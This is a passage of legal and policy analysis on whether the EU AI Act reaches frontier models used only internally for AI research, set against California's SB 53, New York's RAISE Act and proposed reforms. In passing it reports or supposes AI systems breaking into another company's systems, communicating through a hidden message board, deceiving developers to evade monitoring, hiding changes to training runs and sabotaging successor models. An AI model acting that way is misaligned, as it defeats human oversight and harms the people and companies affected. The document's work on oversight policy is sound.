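A company might instead arrange its work so that release and first use never seem to happen. Meszaros and colleagues, whose article on healthcare appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, list four hypothetical ways to use real-world data while claiming that a medical AI is still in the laboratory:

- A Belgian company hires an Indian company to test its model on patients in India.
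- Developers feed small amounts of live data into what they call a simulation.
- Developers split a diagnostic platform into three systems. They submit the one that prepares images for approved real-world testing and keep the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they benefit from the results.
- A silent device in a hospital room streams consultations to the laboratory, where the developers test predictions that no doctor at the hospital sees.

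Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because they read Article 2 as covering any system that affects people in the Union. Their reading is broader than the article's wording, which makes coverage depend on events such as supply, use and the use of output. It is also less reassuring about AI research than about medicine, because an agent that writes training code may not affect any particular person.

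An AI company could try splitting by hiding C behind another model. The Dublin engineers would give tasks only to an agent built on A, which is already on sale, and that agent would send the hard problems to C. The company would say that only A was in service. This argument should fail, because an AI system includes the models that produce its output, and C would produce much of that output.

Dividing the work among models that really are separate is harder to challenge. Five specialised models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each would all be under the systemic-risk threshold, although their combined total would be twice the threshold. The company would probably lose some capability, since one large model can usually do things that several small ones cannot.

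*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies conduct that makes economic sense and complies with the letter of the Act but defeats its purpose. The paper calls this "avoision", a legal term for conduct that falls between avoidance and evasion. Its examples include a company that presents commercial work as research, and one that moves work into a research unit knowing that some of the data or models will probably leak into its products.

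In the chain, the company could call C a scientific instrument and avoid looking closely at how its findings reach the next update of B. The sole-purpose test should catch this, but only if somebody can trace the findings. Yew and colleagues note that companies with a lot of data have trouble tracking where it came from.

They also suggest that a company might have a person formally make each decision, so that the software only advises and is arguably not autonomous enough to be an AI system. This argument seems weak for a research agent. The definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy", and an agent that works out what code to write has some autonomy even if an engineer approves every change.

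A company that trains frontier models would have more reason to want secrecy, or to avoid having to stop and assess a model before using it, than to save money on compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, which is trivial for such a company, so the cost of compliance would probably not be the motive.

They compare the research label to whaling, where Japan used a scientific exemption in international rules to kill about 330 whales a year. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that one of Japan's programmes was not for scientific research. The judges examined whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, rather than what officials had intended. A similar test would suit C, because Meszaros and colleagues are right that a developer's original intent is hard to prove. A court could check whether the experiments C runs,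 and what the company does with the results, fit the scientific aims the company claims.

Constant small updates are the least promising route. The guidelines treat all the versions as one model, so the use of C that began in October would count for the later versions too. If the Act covers C, the updates could add to the company's work, because PPC Land quotes the guidelines as requiring providers to keep a model's documentation current "throughout its entire lifecycle".

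### Narrow exceptions and abuse of law

A regulator could use two principles from the EU courts against these arrangements. One is that courts interpret exceptions narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had installed a camera after attacks on his home, and it also filmed the public street. EU data protection law excluded purely personal or household activities, but the Court of Justice held that this exclusion had to be read narrowly and did not cover the camera. The case is a close parallel because the household exclusion, like Article 2(8), put an activity outside an entire law.

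In *Horizon College* (2007), a case about a tax exemption for education, the Court held that even a strict interpretation must not deprive an exemption of its intended effect. A company could cite this case if a regulator argued that one engineer's use of one snapshot ended the exclusion for all later training.

The principle also applies only to exceptions. The Commission can use it against the claim that research never ends and to limit the research exception in Article 3(63), but not to show that the company has placed C on the market, because that is a condition for the model duties to apply rather than an exception to them.

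The other principle is the prohibition of abuse of law. *Emsland-Stärke* (2000) concerned export refunds for starch products that a German company sent to Switzerland, from where lorries carried them straight back into the Community. The Court held that abuse requires both that the company met the formal requirements without achieving the purpose of the rules, and that it intended to gain an advantage by meeting those requirements artificially.

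Hiding C behind A's agent for no technical reason could meet both conditions. Never selling C probably would not, because declining to sell a product creates nothing artificial, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep a model in-house, such as cost, trade secrets or fear of misuse.

Even a finding of abuse might not support a fine. In *Halifax* (2006), which concerned a bank's arrangements to recover value added tax on new call centres, the Court held that a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Normally, the company loses the advantage it gained through the abuse. For C, that could mean complying with the model duties from then on. Both cases were about money that a company claimed from public authorities, so it is uncertain how far the Court would use the principle to impose safety duties.

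### What a regulator could know about C

All these arguments depend on facts the company holds. Much of what outsiders know about internal use comes from documents that accompany a release, such as the system cards Pistillo cites for GPT-4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. C will never be released, so the company may never publish a system card for it. OpenAI's research model became widely known only after it had broken into another company's systems.

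B's paperwork is the AI Office's best chance of learning about C early. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must describe in B's Model Report how B is used to develop other models, so the report should mention the work on C at least in general terms. The notice about computing power is less reliable, because the company could say it need not submit one for a model it will never sell.

The Commission can also question the company as the provider of A and B. Access records, the cluster's job history and the list of the agent's code changes would show when C started work and how many people relied on it. They would be weaker evidence of why the company built C. If the company had never sold a model in the Union, the AI Office might not know there was anything to ask about.

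Voluntary reports do not solve this problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Huxiu's commentary makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach. It says outside security experts found that an OpenAI team saw models communicating through a hidden message board in May and June and let training continue, and that the report omitted this.

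Amodei proposes solving this with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator in the Dublin office could see that C was running the research without waiting for a report to mention it. The Act does not require companies to admit such evaluators, and the evaluators would help the AI Office only if they were free to tell it what they saw.

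### Which facts change the answer

Across the cases so far, a few facts make most of the difference.

| Fact | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The company releases the model in the Union | The model duties apply, including to the model's use in research |
| Staff in the Union rely on an agent for work | The agent is in service, and the model inside it may count as placed on the market |
| Only researchers use the agent | The agent is still in service, but the case for covering the model is weaker |
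| Researchers built the model solely for science and use it only for that | The model stays outside the Act, even in use |
| The agent, its users and its results all stay outside the Union | The agent and an unreleased model inside it are probably outside the Act |
| A successor has its own large pre-training run | It is normally a new model, with its own period of excluded development |

A model's capabilities help to determine which duties apply, but they do not by themselves end either exclusion. Neither the length of the research programme nor the company's use of words such as "prototype" affects whether the exclusions apply. A company can also put an agent into service while it is still training the underlying model.

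The Act also treats a model the same way whether people or another model designed it. In the example, B's status in each month would have been the same if A had played no part in building it. A's role mainly affects the company's duties regarding A.

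## Laws that name internal use, and proposals to change the EU's rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could cover C, the last model in the chain, as soon as the company uses it for research. The law expressly mentions internal use and has no exclusion for research, so it does not matter whether C is on a market. Pistillo contrasts it with the AI Act, which does not clearly state that it covers internal models or systems.

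### California's duty on internal use

Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a different bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its internal-use duties on any "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the AI Act's. A company can meet the definition on the first day of a training run, before it has released anything.

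The company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.

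Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal for them.

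The company must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. No injury is required, so an agent that hid its changes to a training run could cause a reportable incident in California even if it caused none of the harms on the AI Act's list.

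Suppose the company in the chain is based in San Francisco and has revenue of several billion dollars a year. It trained A with 5 × 10^25 operations, B with 3 × 10^26 and C with 10^27. A is below California's threshold, so the internal-use duty does not cover A's research in January and February. The duty covers B from March, six months before customers can buy it, and C from October. On the narrowest reading of the AI Act, the model doing the research has no systemic-risk duties for nine months of that year, compared with two months without the internal-use duty under California's law.

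The public would still learn little about C. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The company would therefore publish a report on B in September but never one on C.

The duty is also fairly light. The company writes its own framework, and the law does not define "extensively". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If C made its successor slightly less honest, that might never qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's maximum for a large company. SB 53 also gives state officials no power to test C. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by a campaign group, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".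 California's law covers more internal use than the AI Act clearly does, but the Commission has stronger powers over the models under its jurisdiction.

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same internal-use duty from 1 January 2027, with summaries due every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also covers internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

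### Four ways to change or clarify the EU's rules

The EU could settle the status of internal models in several ways. The dates below are rough estimates, based partly on how long similar steps have taken.

| Route | Who would act | Legal force | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on companies or courts, but a guide to enforcement | First half of 2027 |
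| Changed Code of Practice | The AI Office and the Code's drafters; companies decide whether to sign | Voluntary | Late 2027 |
| Amended Act | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council adopt | Binding | Late 2027, but probably later |
| Court ruling | The Court of Justice, once a suitable case reaches it | Binding throughout the Union | 2028 or later |

The Commission could revise its guidelines quickly. It consulted on the current ones in April 2025, published them that July, and has already promised to clarify both exclusions. It could state that building the next model is an "essential" internal process, and that the research exception in Article 3(63) ends once staff rely on a model for their work. Companies would then know what the AI Office would argue. But guidelines only interpret the Act, so they would not help the Commission if a court held that the articles exclude internal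 models.

Only an amendment could add a new duty to the Act. To cover C beyond doubt, the legislature would need to add the internal use of systemic-risk models to Article 2(1)(a) and to the definition of a provider. It would also need to narrow the exception in Article 3(63), because otherwise C might still not count as a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) could stay as it is, because its exclusion already ends when a model is "put into service", but the legislature would have to define that phrase for models.

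Changing recital 97 alone would achieve much less. An amending law normally has its own recitals and leaves the original ones untouched. A new recital could strengthen the case that the Act covers models inside internal agents, but a company could still argue that the articles do not support that reading.

The legal commentary in Huxiu predicts that laws will develop a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model. It suggests duties such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, isolating test networks and reporting security incidents. Such a category would go further than covering internal use, because it would apply to work that Article 2(8) now excludes.

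The EU can amend the Act quickly: the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect the following July. But an amendment that added duties for the largest AI companies would probably take longer than one that mostly relaxed them. The original Act took more than three years.

The AI Office could learn more about research agents through a revised Code, without new legislation. Signatories could report how many hours agents work, or tell the Office before they let an agent launch training runs on its own. The first Code took about ten months to draft. A revised one would bind only the companies that signed it, and could not bring C under the Act.

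Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the next revision include a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the points where developers make value judgments. Companies would have to say where their decisions fall in it and disclose the principles behind them, but the taxonomy would not tell them which choice to make. One of her examples is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A similar entry for internal use could record why a company thought an agent was ready to work on its successor.

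The Court of Justice would give the most authoritative interpretation of the current text, which would normally apply from the date the rules took effect. But the Court has to wait for a case to reach it, most likely after the Commission fines a company over an internal model and the company challenges the fine, first in the EU's General Court. That could take years, since the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December 2026.

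### Proposals for access and verification

Most current proposals concern what officials can see and would not change the wording of Article 2. Pistillo cites two reports from 2025 that made early recommendations on internal deployment.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Charlotte Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal systems, decide which staff may use those systems and for what purposes, set up internal oversight bodies, and share some information with governments. A written policy on use would also be useful under the AI Act, as evidence of an agent's intended purpose and of when staff began to rely on it.

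In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney address their proposals mainly to the United States. They want the government to see more of companies' internal systems through expanded evaluations, and to help companies protect those systems from foreign intelligence services. One danger they discuss is that an internal model could sabotage its successor.

According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed the more intrusive step of placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Such a team could see that C was running the research even if no report mentioned C. The Commission can already evaluate a model and demand access to it, but keeping a team in a company's offices permanently would probably require the company's consent or new legislation. A team that entered by consent would also have to avoid depending on the company's goodwill.

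The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. The three organisations are concerned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

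Verifying computing power would be especially useful for internal models, because a large training run is hard to hide from someone who can inspect a data centre's records. An inspector could learn that C existed before anyone decided whether the Act covered it. As a simpler first step, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, so the state would know of the company even if it never released a model.

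The EU would need more staff for any of this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported earlier in 2026 that European authorities had very little insight into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although the British AI Security Institute had tested it directly.

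According to Uuk, the AI Office presented an overview of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The Forum brings together commercial and non-commercial interests to advise the Commission. Its members also discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future advice. Uuk does not report any proposal by the AI Office to change the Act's scope.

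### The case against a wider scope

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "scientific research shall be free of constraint". This freedom is not obviously limited to universities. A rule that required official approval before each experiment would severely restrict it, and officials are poorly placed to judge which experiments are worth doing.

The Charter does allow proportionate limits for important public interests. A duty to assess an agent's risks and send the regulator a confidential summary would still let researchers choose their questions. It would be easier to justify than a power to stop a training run, although a regulator that only received summaries might learn of a danger and be unable to act. How much the Act intrudes on research depends more on the duties it imposes than on whether its scope includes research.

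Universities and small companies have more reason to fear a change that simply deleted or narrowed the exclusions. A university would have to apply the same definitions as OpenAI with fewer lawyers. Wernick and Meding already find the exclusions too narrow for academics who publish their models.

A computing threshold would resolve most of this concern. A duty on internal use that applied only above 10^25 operations would start at a hundred times the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. California's stated aim is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and New York also exempts universities engaged in academic research. Such thresholds would not solve the problem with publication that Wernick and Meding raise.

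Small companies are harder to exempt safely. A well-funded start-up could train a model above 10^26 operations and use it only for research. With no revenue and no large affiliates, it would escape California's internal-use duty, even if its model were as dangerous as C. The AI Act has no revenue condition for systemic-risk models. Keeping it that way would cover the start-up, but the company would have few people to carry out its duties. The EU could reduce the company's paperwork while keeping the security and risk-assessment requirements.

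Wider rules might also drive research abroad. A company can already keep an unreleased model outside the Act by confining its agents, staff and results to countries outside the EU, and a new duty on internal use within the EU would give it another reason to do so. The EU might then lose research jobs without the models becoming any safer.

The EU could reduce the incentive to move research abroad by tying the duty to sales. A company that sold a systemic-risk model in the EU would have to assess and report how it had used unreleased models to build it, wherever the work took place. However, the United States might object to European supervision of research on American soil, and the rule would not cover a company that sold nothing in the EU.

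An international agreement would address the problem more directly. On 1 December 2026, Hungary's minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, called on the EU to act together and initiate one (Ancsy, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. However, Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that Brussels has so far failed to persuade President Trump.

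Critics can also argue that product law is the wrong tool. Its duties protect people who receive a product, and its main sanctions keep the product away from them, but nobody outside the company receives C. The AI Act also rests mainly on the EU's power to improve the internal market, which creates a constitutional difficulty. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because that power did not support so broad a ban. A company could similarly challenge a rule on models that never enter any market.

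The Act already goes some way beyond ordinary product law, since it covers systems that companies build for their own use and requires providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The legislature could defend extending it further on the grounds that C shapes products sold in every member state and that separate national laws on internal models would divide the market.

It could also put the duty in a separate law modelled on the EU's Seveso rules on major industrial accidents, which apply to a plant that holds more than a set quantity of dangerous substances, whether or not the operator sells them. A comparable AI law could require security, oversight and emergency planning from any company that runs a model above a computing threshold. This would fit internal research better than the rules on placing a model on the market. But it would take years to negotiate, and the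 legislature would still have to decide how much of the work before a model's first use to regulate.
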